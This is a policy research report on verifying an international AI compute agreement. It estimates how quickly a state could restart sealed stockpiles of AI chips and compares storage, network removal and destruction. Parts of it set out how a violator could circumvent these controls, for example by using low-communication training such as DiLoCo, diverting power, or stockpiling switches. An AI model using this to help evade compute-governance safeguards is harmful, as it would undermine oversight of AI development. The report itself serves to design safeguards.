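Supporters of storage and supporters of destruction both want to prevent a sudden breakout. Much of their disagreement is about facts, most importantly how much longer it takes to replace chips than to restart them. If a state could buy or make a million H100-equivalents in a few months, destroying the old ones would cost a great deal and delay a breakout only slightly. The delay would be much longer if replacement took several years.

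The answer also depends on how long stored chips remain useful. By 2040, some chips put into cold storage in 2030 might no longer work, and newer chips might do the same job with much less power. Supporters of destruction would then have less to fear from the old stockpile, but its owners would also gain less by keeping it.

Storage is safer if other countries can detect a restart and stop it before the cluster is working. This depends partly on equipment, such as cameras and power meters, and partly on whether governments would act on what they saw. If the chips were destroyed, governments would have less to do during a crisis, but they would still have to watch for new chip production and hidden chips.

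The case for keeping a reserve of sealed chips depends partly on how many chips a rival could hide. A reserve is valuable to an honest government if its rival might have secretly kept several hundred thousand chips. If inspectors can find nearly all hidden chips, the reserve is less useful, and each country's sealed chips may be the largest remaining threat to the other.

Both views depend on how long the agreement is likely to last. One of Plan A's planners puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. A government facing those odds has to plan for a restart as a likely event. It might keep its chips to avoid falling behind, or want everyone's chips destroyed so that the race would start slowly.

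## How long stored chips take to become a working cluster

Nobody seems to have shut down a very large AI data centre for years and then restarted it, so the best evidence comes from companies that built new ones as fast as they could. A builder has to do almost everything a violator would have to do with stored chips, and usually more, so construction times are a rough upper limit on restart times. A violator might be slower if it had lost its skilled staff, or if foreign suppliers refused to sell it spare parts.

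In many of these projects, the chips were ready before the building or its power supply. Chips sealed in a data hall that kept its power connection might be running again in months, while the same chips stored in a warehouse could sit unused for years until a data hall with power was available.

### The 122-day cluster in Memphis

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. On 2 September 2024, Musk wrote that 100,000 H100s had come online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia, which supplied the chips, gave the same figure and said training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor, according to IT-Online. Lockwood also attributes these figures to Nvidia in notes on the site.

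Both numbers come from the companies that did the work, and it isn't clear what they counted as the start. The 122-day figure is believable, though, because xAI later worked at a similar pace at a second site, where outsiders could follow its progress in satellite images.

The 19 days run from the first rack's arrival to the start of training, when some of the 100,000 chips may not yet have been running. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a case study by gentic.news, dates the first working chips to July 2024. If training began with those chips, the first rack arrived by about 12 July and the full cluster took at least seven weeks from then, a rate of at most 60,000 chips a month. The next 100,000 took 92 days, or about 33,000 a month, according to Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage*.

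### Restarting chips sealed in place

If the chips are still in their racks, a violator would not need to move the hardware, find a building or install racks. It would first take control of the site and break the seals, which could take a few hours if the inspectors left peacefully, but engineers would want to check for damage before switching anything on.

Restoring power might take a week or two if the transformers are still there and the utility has kept the capacity free, which it might not have. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tracks sites where it could lose power it has already secured, partly because some contracts have use-it-or-lose-it clauses, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A sealed data centre uses almost no electricity, so over ten years its utility could easily promise the 1.4 gigawatts to someone else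 unless the agreement or the government reserved it.

Cooling would probably take longer. Many newer racks use liquid cooling, so engineers would have to refill the pipes, flush out dirt, check for leaks and run the pumps and chillers under load. Electricians could work on the power supply at the same time, and both teams could finish one hall before moving to the next.

Once a hall had power and cooling, engineers could turn on the servers and update their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. They would then run the chips at full load and replace any that failed. Years in storage might raise the failure rate, but even new clusters need this step. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a comparison of 84 companies that rent out AI chips, expect operators to check for memory errors, overheating, chips that stop responding and network links that drop out.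 Operators should also confirm that chips on different servers exchange data at full speed, and that a training job spread across many servers runs as fast as it should.

Nanos and colleagues needed about five days to test a cluster, but some companies took much longer to get one ready. Many delayed the handover for weeks, and some first tried to install Slurm, a common program for assigning jobs to servers, about a week before the handover. Part of the delay came from companies improving their services to get a better rating, so an experienced operator that had saved its old settings would probably be quicker.

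Copying the software is a small part of the work. The best companies in the comparison downloaded a 22-gigabyte package of standard training software in under ten seconds, and many of the weaker ones needed more than four minutes. Engineers would spend most of the software setup time getting the scheduler, storage and network settings to work together. They could start on this with a few test servers while other staff were still filling the cooling system.

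A data centre needs few people to keep it running. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, reports that a 60-megawatt AI site in Texas will have 24 permanent jobs. At the same ratio, the reference stockpile would need about 560 people, plus the engineers who run the training. A government could recall most of them before it broke any seals, but the specialists might have found other work, and few would have experience with ten-year-old equipment.

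The times below are assumptions for a site that has kept its power connection, cooling plant and spare parts.

| Step | Assumed time | What can happen alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Take control and break the seals | Up to 3 days | Recalling staff |
| Restore power | 1–2 weeks | Cooling, staffing and software |
| Refill and test cooling | 2–4 weeks | Power, staffing and software |
| Recall staff | 1–4 weeks | Power, cooling and software |
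| Restore scheduling and training software | 1–3 weeks | Power, cooling and chip testing |
| Update firmware, test the first chips and replace faulty ones | 2–3 weeks | Power and cooling in other halls |
| Test the chips as a cluster and start a run | About 1 week | Testing more chips |

The minimum time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Here, the steps are access, cooling, chip testing and starting the run, which together take five to eight and a half weeks. The three to four weeks allowed for testing and starting the run look reasonable, since xAI took 19 days from its first rack to training and also had to install the racks.

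The violator could start a forbidden run with the first 10,000 chips and add more as they passed their tests.

### Moving and installing stored servers

If the chips are stored as servers, the violator also has to move them into a data hall and connect them. The amount of work depends on how the servers are designed. A million H100s would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips are each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents and come in racks of 72, so the same computing power would fit in about 5,600 racks.

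The closest commercial example is Amazon, which has been keeping some of its GB300 racks in warehouses until its data centres are ready. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that the GB200 version costs about $3 million a rack. At that price, the August deliveries would come to about 1,700 racks, or 300,000 H100-equivalents.

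An Amazon spokesperson said the company normally stores hardware near the site where it will be used, according to 龙. A treaty could instead require storage hundreds of kilometres from any suitable data centre. But trucks could cover that distance in days, and the first racks could arrive while engineers were still testing the cooling.

If the halls were ready, the first chips could therefore be running about as soon as chips sealed in place. After that, the timing would depend on how fast crews could install and test the rest. The rates at the first Colossus site, 33,000 to 60,000 H100s a month, would be too slow for the reference stockpile. Even at 60,000 a month, a million H100s would take almost 17 months to install.

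Newer racks take less time to install for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that xAI's second Memphis site had a capacity of 1.11 million H100-equivalents. By November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1.48 million, an increase of about 120,000 a month, though some of that may reflect the timing of satellite images and company announcements.

SpaceX planned a faster expansion in late September, when it aimed to add another 660,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). That would be about 200,000 a month, or more in H100-equivalents if the chips are newer than the H100. But the company was still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online.

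A violator with stored servers wouldn't have to wait for factory deliveries, but it would be working with old equipment that crews had already disconnected once, perhaps without the manufacturer's help. A rate of 100,000 H100-equivalents a month seems a fair assumption for stored servers. For a stockpile of only H100s, that rate would require several sites working at the pace of the first Colossus.

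### Putting stored parts back into servers

Storing the chips apart from their servers would add another step. For a million H100s, technicians would have to fit eight chips into each of 125,000 servers and test the result. If each server took four hours, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about three months for 1,000 technicians. The four-hour figure is an assumption, and parts that broke or didn't fit would add to it.

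The technicians could reassemble servers while other teams restored power and cooling, and send them to the data halls as they finished them. Reassembly might delay the first chips by about a month. After that, the technicians would reassemble servers about three times as fast as the assumed installation rate, so they wouldn't slow the restart any further.

This estimate assumes the violator kept the matching servers. If inspectors had destroyed them, the violator would need 125,000 new ones, with processors, memory, power supplies and cooling parts that fit an old chip design. The restart would then depend on whether a factory could still make them. An agreement to store parts should therefore also set rules for the empty servers.

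### Chips can wait years for power

Stored chips are of little use without a data centre to put them in. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building needs 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and longer if the power or cooling isn't ready. During that time, crews fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The Texas site that Bacudo describes should take less than eight months in total, which its developer says is less than half the usual time. It needs about 300 construction workers. The reference stockpile would need 23 sites of that size.

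Two large American sites are good comparisons for the reference stockpile. In March 2025, xAI bought an empty warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the site had some racks in place by July and about 200 megawatts of cooling by 22 August. They estimate that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to get as far at their site in Abilene, Texas.

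Filling the rest of the warehouse took longer. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 by May 2026, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026). By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated the site had at least 830 megawatts of server power, enough for about 975,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio in its August estimate. The fastest builder on record therefore needed almost 16 months to go from an empty warehouse to a cluster the size of the reference stockpile. It had to raise money and wait for chips, which would not delay a violator with a warehouse full of chips.

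Abilene had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, almost exactly the size of the reference stockpile. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the whole project at about two years, with a few thousand construction workers. The sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Some of these dates were forecasts, and not all of them were met. In 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt by July 2026. Its November estimates suggest that three had done so, while Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, were probably still below it.

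Connecting to power is often the slowest step. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to an American grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. In Britain, Microsoft withdrew from a planned site in Loughton, near London, because the grid might not be able to supply it until the early to mid 2030s. Ad Valorem's *Microsoft Walked Away From 23,040 GPUs Because the Grid Had No Power* (2026) reports that the site was due to open in early 2027 with 23,040 GB300s. The chips would have needed only about 50 megawatts.

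Amazon has had the same problem with chips already in its warehouses. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but not enough electricity to turn them on, according to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*. In August, one team still had no clear forecast for getting the racks into data centres. Labour is also short. Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so that pipefitters and electricians can live there for the two or three years its project will take.

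Microsoft's delays are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025) reported that many of the company's American data center regions were short of space or servers, and that restrictions on new customers were expected to last until mid-2026 in some of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. In August 2026, the Guardian, citing internal documents, reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed. That total had barely changed in a year, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026).

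The Microsoft figures don't prove Zitron's conclusion in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that most of the GPUs Nvidia sells to big cloud companies take years to install. A flat total could also mean that Microsoft wasn't getting enough chips, which is International Business Times's explanation. Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates, and in July it reported adding another gigawatt of capacity in one quarter, as eWEEK's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) notes. The Amazon documents are better evidence that finished racks can sit idle for lack of power.

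### How a government could find power faster

A government breaking a treaty could ignore some of the rules that cause these delays for companies. Much of the 55 months is spent waiting in a queue, which a government could skip. The physical work can be much quicker. The local utility built a 150-megawatt substation for the first Colossus site in 97 days, according to gentic.news, and xAI ran gas turbines in the meantime.

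Supplying 1.4 gigawatts this way is harder. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI rented many of the turbines from Solaris, whose entire fleet in 2025 was 600 megawatts. Solaris expected to have just over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, about two years after the project began.

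A government could also take electricity from an existing user. Some aluminium smelters use 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts, so closing one would free enough electricity for most or all of the stockpile, and a grid connection to carry it. The government would still have to fit out a building nearby. A data centre can also reuse an old factory's electrical equipment. OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation that already serves the factory there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

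Another option is to split the stockpile between sites. Epoch AI identified 23 American gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, so two to five of them could power the reference stockpile. Its analysis suggests that distant sites connected by fast enough fibre-optic cables could train one model together with little loss of speed.

The quickest option might be to use data centres that are already running. Most proposals would leave many AI chips in use under monitoring, and there are far more ordinary data centres than AI ones. Only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity are for AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Zitron quotes. A government could order companies to replace other servers with the stored ones. Older halls usually can't cool tightly packed AI servers, so crews might have to space the servers out or add cooling. Customers would also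 lose services they depend on, which could make the government hesitate.

Moving complete servers to a warehouse delays a breakout by perhaps five months if the old halls stay ready. If the agreement also requires the halls to be stripped and their power given to other users, the delay could be most of a year, or several years if the violator can't find a shortcut. Negotiators who want to keep the chips but slow down a breakout could therefore add more delay by dismantling the power and cooling equipment than by taking the chips out of their servers.

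### The restart schedule for the worked example

In the worked example, the reference stockpile is sealed in place, with its cooling plant intact and its power still reserved. Chips start coming online after two months, at 200,000 a month, so all one million are running by the end of month seven.

The two months are close to the long end of the five to eight and a half weeks estimated above. The monthly rate has less evidence behind it. It is more than three times the fastest rate at the first Colossus site, where crews had to install the racks and cables as well as test them. The rate would be reasonable for a stockpile divided among five sites, each with a team testing 40,000 chips a month, but a single team at one site might be slower.

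The installation rate differs for the other storage conditions. Installation records suggest a rate of about 100,000 chips a month for chips stored in servers. The schedule for an empty building is based on Colossus 2, with the first chips running after five months and all one million after 16.

| Storage condition and site | First chips running | Added each month | All one million running |
|---|---|---|---|
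| Sealed in place, power reserved | After 2 months | 200,000 | End of month 7 |
| Stored as servers, data halls ready | After 2 months | 100,000 | End of month 12 |
| Stored as parts, matching servers kept and halls ready | After 3 months | 100,000 | End of month 13 |
| Stored as servers, empty building without power | After 5 months | About 90,000 | End of month 16 |

Every figure in the table is an assumption. For chips sealed in place, the schedule depends most on how many chips operators can test and repair each month. At 400,000 a month, the whole stockpile would be running by the middle of month five. At 100,000, it would take until the end of month 12. None of these schedules includes a delay for missing or faulty network equipment.

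## Whether network equipment would delay the restart

If the chips were sealed in place, a violator would mostly have to find and replace faulty network parts. But an agreement could require owners to remove the switches and cables and either store them elsewhere or destroy them. The violator then couldn't use its million chips as a training cluster until it found another network or a way to train without one.

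### What the network carries

Large models don't fit on one chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the memory needed to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at up to 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 10.8 terabytes would take at least 135 of them. Developers divide each layer of the model between neighbouring chips, put different layers on different servers, and train several copies of the whole model on different data.

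Chips that split a model's layer between them exchange results several times per layer, so they need the fastest links. Nvidia calls its version NVLink, and it runs only inside a server or, in newer designs, a rack. All other traffic between chips crosses a second network of InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. Copper cables can carry this traffic a few metres. Longer connections use optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back.

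*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates the network traffic from training Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Each group of 128 H100s trained its own copy of the model. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds, after which each group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of corrections to the parameters, or 131 gigabytes a second. Over a single office-grade connection of one gigabit per second, each exchange would take 1.8 hours, making training about a thousand times slower.

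### Counting switches, transceivers and cables

Patel and Nishball describe clusters of 98,304 H100s, each with a 400-gigabit connection. With 128-port switches, three tiers are enough to connect them all at full speed. Switches in the lower two tiers use half their ports to face the chips and half to face the tier above, while the top tier uses all its ports to face down. For *N* chips, the number of switches is therefore

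*N*/64 + *N*/64 + *N*/128

This gives 3,840 switches. Each chip needs one link at each tier, which makes about 295,000 links in total. The network needs about 344,000 transceivers, one for each chip and one for every two switch ports in use.

The same method works for a much smaller cluster of about 1,000 H100s, which uses 64-port switches in two tiers. It gives 48 switches, matching NVIDIA's *Major Components*, and 1,536 transceivers on the switches, matching ATOP Technology's *How Many Optical Transceivers Does an NVIDIA H100 Cluster Really Need?* (2024). The totals below leave out the 16 additional switches that NVIDIA lists for a separate storage network.

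| | 98,304 H100s | One million H100s | Same capacity in GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 3,840 | 39,000 | 16,000 |
| Links | 295,000 | 3 million | 1.2 million |
| Transceivers, if every link is optical | 344,000 | 3.5 million | 1.4 million |

The last two columns scale up the first and leave out any links between separate clusters. Their figures are probably too high, because companies save money by building islands of chips with slower links between them. In one Meta design, the links between islands were seven times slower than the links within them. Using copper for the shortest links would also cut the number of transceivers for the H100 stockpile to about two million.

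Epoch AI gives a price of $20,000 for a suitable switch, so 39,000 switches would cost about $780 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

### Who could supply a new network

Nvidia makes both InfiniBand and Ethernet switches. Its main rival in switch chips is Broadcom. Broadcom's customers hire companies such as Celestica to build the switches, and they buy transceivers from firms such as Innolight and Eoptolink. Nvidia and Broadcom are American, while Innolight and Eoptolink are Chinese, so either country could lose an important supplier if trade stopped.

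Past deliveries give a rough idea of the supply of network equipment. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) reports that Nvidia's Ethernet system connects more than a million GPUs at tens of customers, after more than two years in use. A violator with an H100 stockpile would need about as much equipment as all those customers combined. Other product lines add a lot to the world's output, but during a building boom most of that output would already have buyers. The time needed to fill an urgent order would depend on how much of it a government could divert from other customers.

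A state cut off from foreign suppliers might still be able to build the networks it needs. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei uses optical links to join 15,488 of its own chips in an Atlas cluster. About 65 clusters of that size would hold a million chips. China can evidently build large optical networks, but Huawei has postponed foreign sales because it can't meet demand at home. The shortage may be of chips rather than network equipment, in which case a state with a million chips in storage would be better placed than Huawei is now.

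### Keeping the chips but removing the network

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts networking equipment as AI hardware, so inspectors would have grounds to control it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a milder control for chips that stay in use. Groups of about 128 chips would keep fast links inside the group but could send only one megabit per second to the outside, which is enough for answering users' questions but far too slow for ordinary training. The paper acknowledges that a government could easily reverse the limit by swapping the equipment.

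If the parts are in a warehouse, reconnecting them is mainly a labour problem. Assuming each link takes ten minutes, three million links would take 500,000 hours of work, or about three months for 1,000 technicians. They could start while other teams refilled the cooling system, and would then keep up with the restart schedule of 200,000 chips a month.

Finding network faults could take longer than plugging in cables. Khashab and colleagues call the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, because it has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and dust can ruin a connection. Patel and Nishball calculate that even if each chip's link failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within about 26 minutes. In 54 days of training Llama 3, switches and cables caused 35 of 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *An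 Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

But the violator could switch off bad links and start training without a perfect network. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10% of the links between switches in a test cluster, bandwidth fell by 11% and delays rose by 7%.

Destroying the parts would delay the violator longer. The growth of xAI's second Memphis site suggests that one large customer can get network equipment for about 120,000 H100-equivalents a month. The table assumes 100,000 a month for a violator that can still buy abroad and 25,000, which is a guess, for one that mostly can't.

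| Network equipment | First chips running | Added each month | All one million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | After 2 months | 200,000 | End of month 7 |
| Stored separately | After 3 months | 200,000 | End of month 8 |
| Destroyed, foreign suppliers available | After 4 months | 100,000 | End of month 14 |
| Destroyed, few foreign suppliers | After 4 months | 25,000 | End of month 44 |

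Storing the network equipment separately adds about a month, while destroying it could add seven months or several years. The longer delays are less certain because ordinary data centres use many of the same Ethernet switches. A government could buy extra switches before it broke the agreement, or take them from companies afterwards.

Standard Ethernet is a reasonable substitute for the specialised kind. In a test by Khashab and colleagues on 16 servers, a training step took 735 milliseconds with standard Ethernet, 10% longer than the 667 milliseconds with Nvidia's specialised system. The step took 1,180 milliseconds on standard Ethernet when other traffic shared the network, but a violator could keep other traffic off. Nvidia sells the faster system and ran the test, so the gap is unlikely to be an underestimate.

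Slower network equipment might also be enough to restart training. Nvidia's parts list for each H100 server includes two ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, in addition to the eight fast ones for its chips. If inspectors removed only the fast network, 16 servers training a copy of Llama 3.1 could exchange their corrections over the ordinary connections in two to four seconds, depending on the method. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, a 6.2-second training step would take 8 to 10 seconds. Traffic between layers on different servers would add to this, but training would slow down by far less than a factor of ten. An agreement that relied on removing network equipment would have to cover the ordinary connections too.

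Inspectors could also remove the NVLink equipment. In the 72-chip racks, the links run through separate switch trays that only Nvidia makes, so replacements would be hard to find. In an H100 server, the NVLink switches are on the same board as the chips, so removing them would mean taking the server apart.

### Training with little communication

The main objection to relying on network removal is that some training methods hardly need a network. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of chips starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for *H* steps on its own data. If group *m* ends with parameters θₘ, it sends the difference

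Δₘ = θ − θₘ

A coordinator averages the differences, uses the average to make one large correction to θ, and sends the new parameters back to every group. The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of after every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of *H*. They can reduce it further by sending only the largest changes at low precision, and the chips can keep working during the transfer.

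*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that less frequent exchanges could cut the required bandwidth 100-fold, and compression another 100-fold. The Llama 3.1 groups would then need about 13 megabytes a second instead of 131 gigabytes, which a good home internet connection can handle. The proposed limit of one megabit per second is about 100 times lower still and is meant to block even this kind of training.

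Several groups have trained real models in this way:

| Model or test | Size and set-up | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, up to 20 groups over the internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, up to 14 groups over the internet | Chips computing 82.1% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion parameters, 330 contributors over the internet | 63% of a central H100 cluster's efficiency |
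| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | Models of up to 9 billion parameters, 8 groups | Similar benchmark scores to standard training |

The first two figures come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes its training run as the largest of its kind. Each group of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips computed for 20 minutes, then communicated for 70 seconds. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text, the run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

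A model can learn less per operation than it would in a normal cluster, even if its chips are busy 94.5% of the time. The figure for Pluralis-8B, from *Agora* (2026), compares the text processed per unit of computing power, so it includes more of the losses. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that results get worse with more groups or more time between exchanges.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, because the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. Extending this pattern to 10,000 groups gives a sixfold penalty. Applied to the reference stockpile, the same rule gives:

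| Number of groups | H100s in each | Extra computing needed | Time to do the work of a normal 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | None | 29 days |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.6 times | 45 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 times | 71 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 times | 111 days |
| 7,800 | 128 | 5.7 times | 166 days |

Even in the last row, the stockpile could take just four hours to match a normal run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing the network between groups would therefore slow the violator but not stop a forbidden run.

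The penalty might be smaller than the table suggests. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with eight groups matched standard training, with average scores of 64.1% and 64.4%, and that the comparison became more favourable as models grew. It estimates that eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

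Google's method would also suit an old stockpile because the groups of chips don't wait for each other, so one breakdown doesn't stop the rest. Different groups can use different generations of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. The figure for standard training was 58% if it could continue without the failed chips and 27% if it couldn't.

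However, each group still has to hold the whole model. At the six bytes per parameter implied by Patel and Nishball's figures, an H100 server's 640 gigabytes of memory would hold about 107 billion parameters, with no space left for intermediate results. A trillion-parameter model would need groups of at least ten servers with a reasonably fast network between them. *Agora* describes avoiding this by splitting the model itself between computers on the internet, but only for a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

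Isolated servers would also be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Producing the attempts uses much of the computing power but requires little communication between servers. In INTELLECT-2, a run described by Epoch AI, the computers that produced attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. A violator that already had a good model could start improving it before rebuilding the network.

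### Joining distant sites with fast fibre

Companies already train models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They don't have to reduce communication between the sites if the fibre connecting them is fast enough.

Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run would connect 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Neighbouring sites would exchange data at six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange after each five-second step would take about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

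This plan would suit a stockpile split between power plants, but it would not make up for missing equipment inside the data halls, because Epoch AI assumes that each site already has a complete local network. The violator would also have to lay fibre or take over existing cables, though connecting two to five sites would require much less fibre than connecting 23.

### Tests that would narrow the range

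The biggest uncertainty is how much more computing a large model needs when hundreds of separate groups of chips train it. A developer could measure this by training the same model twice with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, once in a normal cluster and once in 100 groups with slow connections between them. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount and at most 20 groups. If the 100 groups needed less than twice as much computing as the cluster, destroying the switches would be a weak safeguard unless inspectors also broke up the groups.

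Negotiators could measure the other delays before signing. They could have a company remove the network from one hall of 10,000 chips and time its staff rebuilding it, first with the original parts and then with whatever parts the staff could find in ordinary data centres. They could also ask suppliers how soon they could deliver 39,000 switches and 3.5 million transceivers.

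## How chips age in storage and when they become obsolete

The restart schedules assume that nearly all the stored chips still work and are worth running. Ten years in a sealed hall could damage some of them, and newer chips could make even the undamaged ones a poor use of electricity. Unlike a broken chip, an obsolete one can still train a model if its owner has nothing better.

### Damage that continues with the power off

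Much of the wear on an AI chip comes from running it and stops when the power is off. High current and repeated heating and cooling gradually damage the silicon and the solder around it. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues linked uncorrectable memory errors in GPUs to high power consumption, though not to higher temperatures.

Other kinds of damage continue. The time scales below are rough engineering expectations, not measurements on AI servers.

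| Cause | What happens in storage | Rough time scale | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisture | Water soaks into boards and chip packages | Days to months in damp air | Dry them before switching on |
| Corrosion | Damp or polluted air attacks contacts and thin metal | Months to years in bad air, decades in clean, dry air | Clean or replace |
| Tin whiskers | Hair-thin crystals grow from tin coatings and cause short circuits | Months to decades | Replace |
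| Capacitors | In types with a liquid filling, the insulating layer weakens and the liquid dries out | Several years | Raise the voltage slowly, or replace |
| Batteries | The cell that keeps a server's clock and settings runs down | 5–10 years | Replace |
| Firmware memory | Electric charge leaks away and corrupts the stored code | 10–20 years | Reload from a backup |
| Thermal paste | The paste between chip and cooler dries out, so the chip overheats | 5 years or more | Clean and reapply |
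| Rubber seals | Seals in the cooling system harden and leak | 5–20 years | Replace |
| Coolant residue | Leftover liquid corrodes metal and feeds bacteria | Weeks to months | Flush, or drain and dry before storage |

Most of these repairs are cheap, but a large stockpile needs many of them. If replacing the thermal paste took 20 minutes a chip, 1,000 technicians would need about two months to service a million chips. Other teams could work on the cooling at the same time.

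The silicon itself probably keeps well. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices* (Smith, Lange and colleagues, 2021) examined 56 batches of chips that the manufacturer Texas Instruments had stored for 10 to 21 years, below 30°C and 80% humidity. It found no sign that storage had made the chips less reliable, and every sample passed a soldering test. However, Texas Instruments has an interest in showing that old stock is still good. The chips were also small and loose, and the moisture-sensitive ones were kept in moisture-proof bags. An H100 comes on a board with memory, power components and hundreds of other parts, any of which could fail first.

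A cheap resistor caused many GPUs to fail in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 GPUs. The resistor, which was on the GPU boards, had no protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Failures rose in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017, and each one required replacing the GPU. Even idle GPUs failed if current was present. Sulphur can also attack silver without any current, so similar corrosion could spread through a sealed stockpile and go unnoticed until the chips are restarted.

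### Controlled storage and plain warehouses

Humidity is probably the most important thing to control. According to I-Connect007's *Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions*, metals start to corrode in air at 40% to 70% relative humidity, depending on the metal. A data hall with its air conditioning off could easily exceed that in a wet climate, and water could condense on cold equipment when the weather changed. Dehumidifiers would prevent most of this and use very little power compared with running the chips.

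Inspectors could use an existing International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for storing electronic components for more than 12 months. One part, *Electronic components* (2017), covers how components deteriorate and how to test them. Another, *Electronic components* (2018), covers storage conditions and building security. Both parts deal with components, so an agreement on whole servers would need extra rules for batteries, seals and coolant.

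A plain warehouse might be good enough for well-packed parts. Madsen (2008), in *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, studied chips kept in uncontrolled indoor conditions and objected that the industry was recycling large numbers of them just because they had spent two years on a shelf. According to Smith and colleagues, that work supported storing chips with one common type of metal contact for more than 15 years. Servers in open racks would probably do worse because they have no sealed packaging.

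Letting the stockpile decay would be a poor way to slow a breakout, because nobody would know how many chips still worked until someone switched them on. A cautious rival would have to assume that most of them still worked.

### Why failure rates in service don't measure storage losses

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of its 419 interruptions and GPU memory caused another 72, as Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. That is about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Meta counted interruptions, and many memory errors need only a restart, but people often quote the figure as a 9% failure rate.

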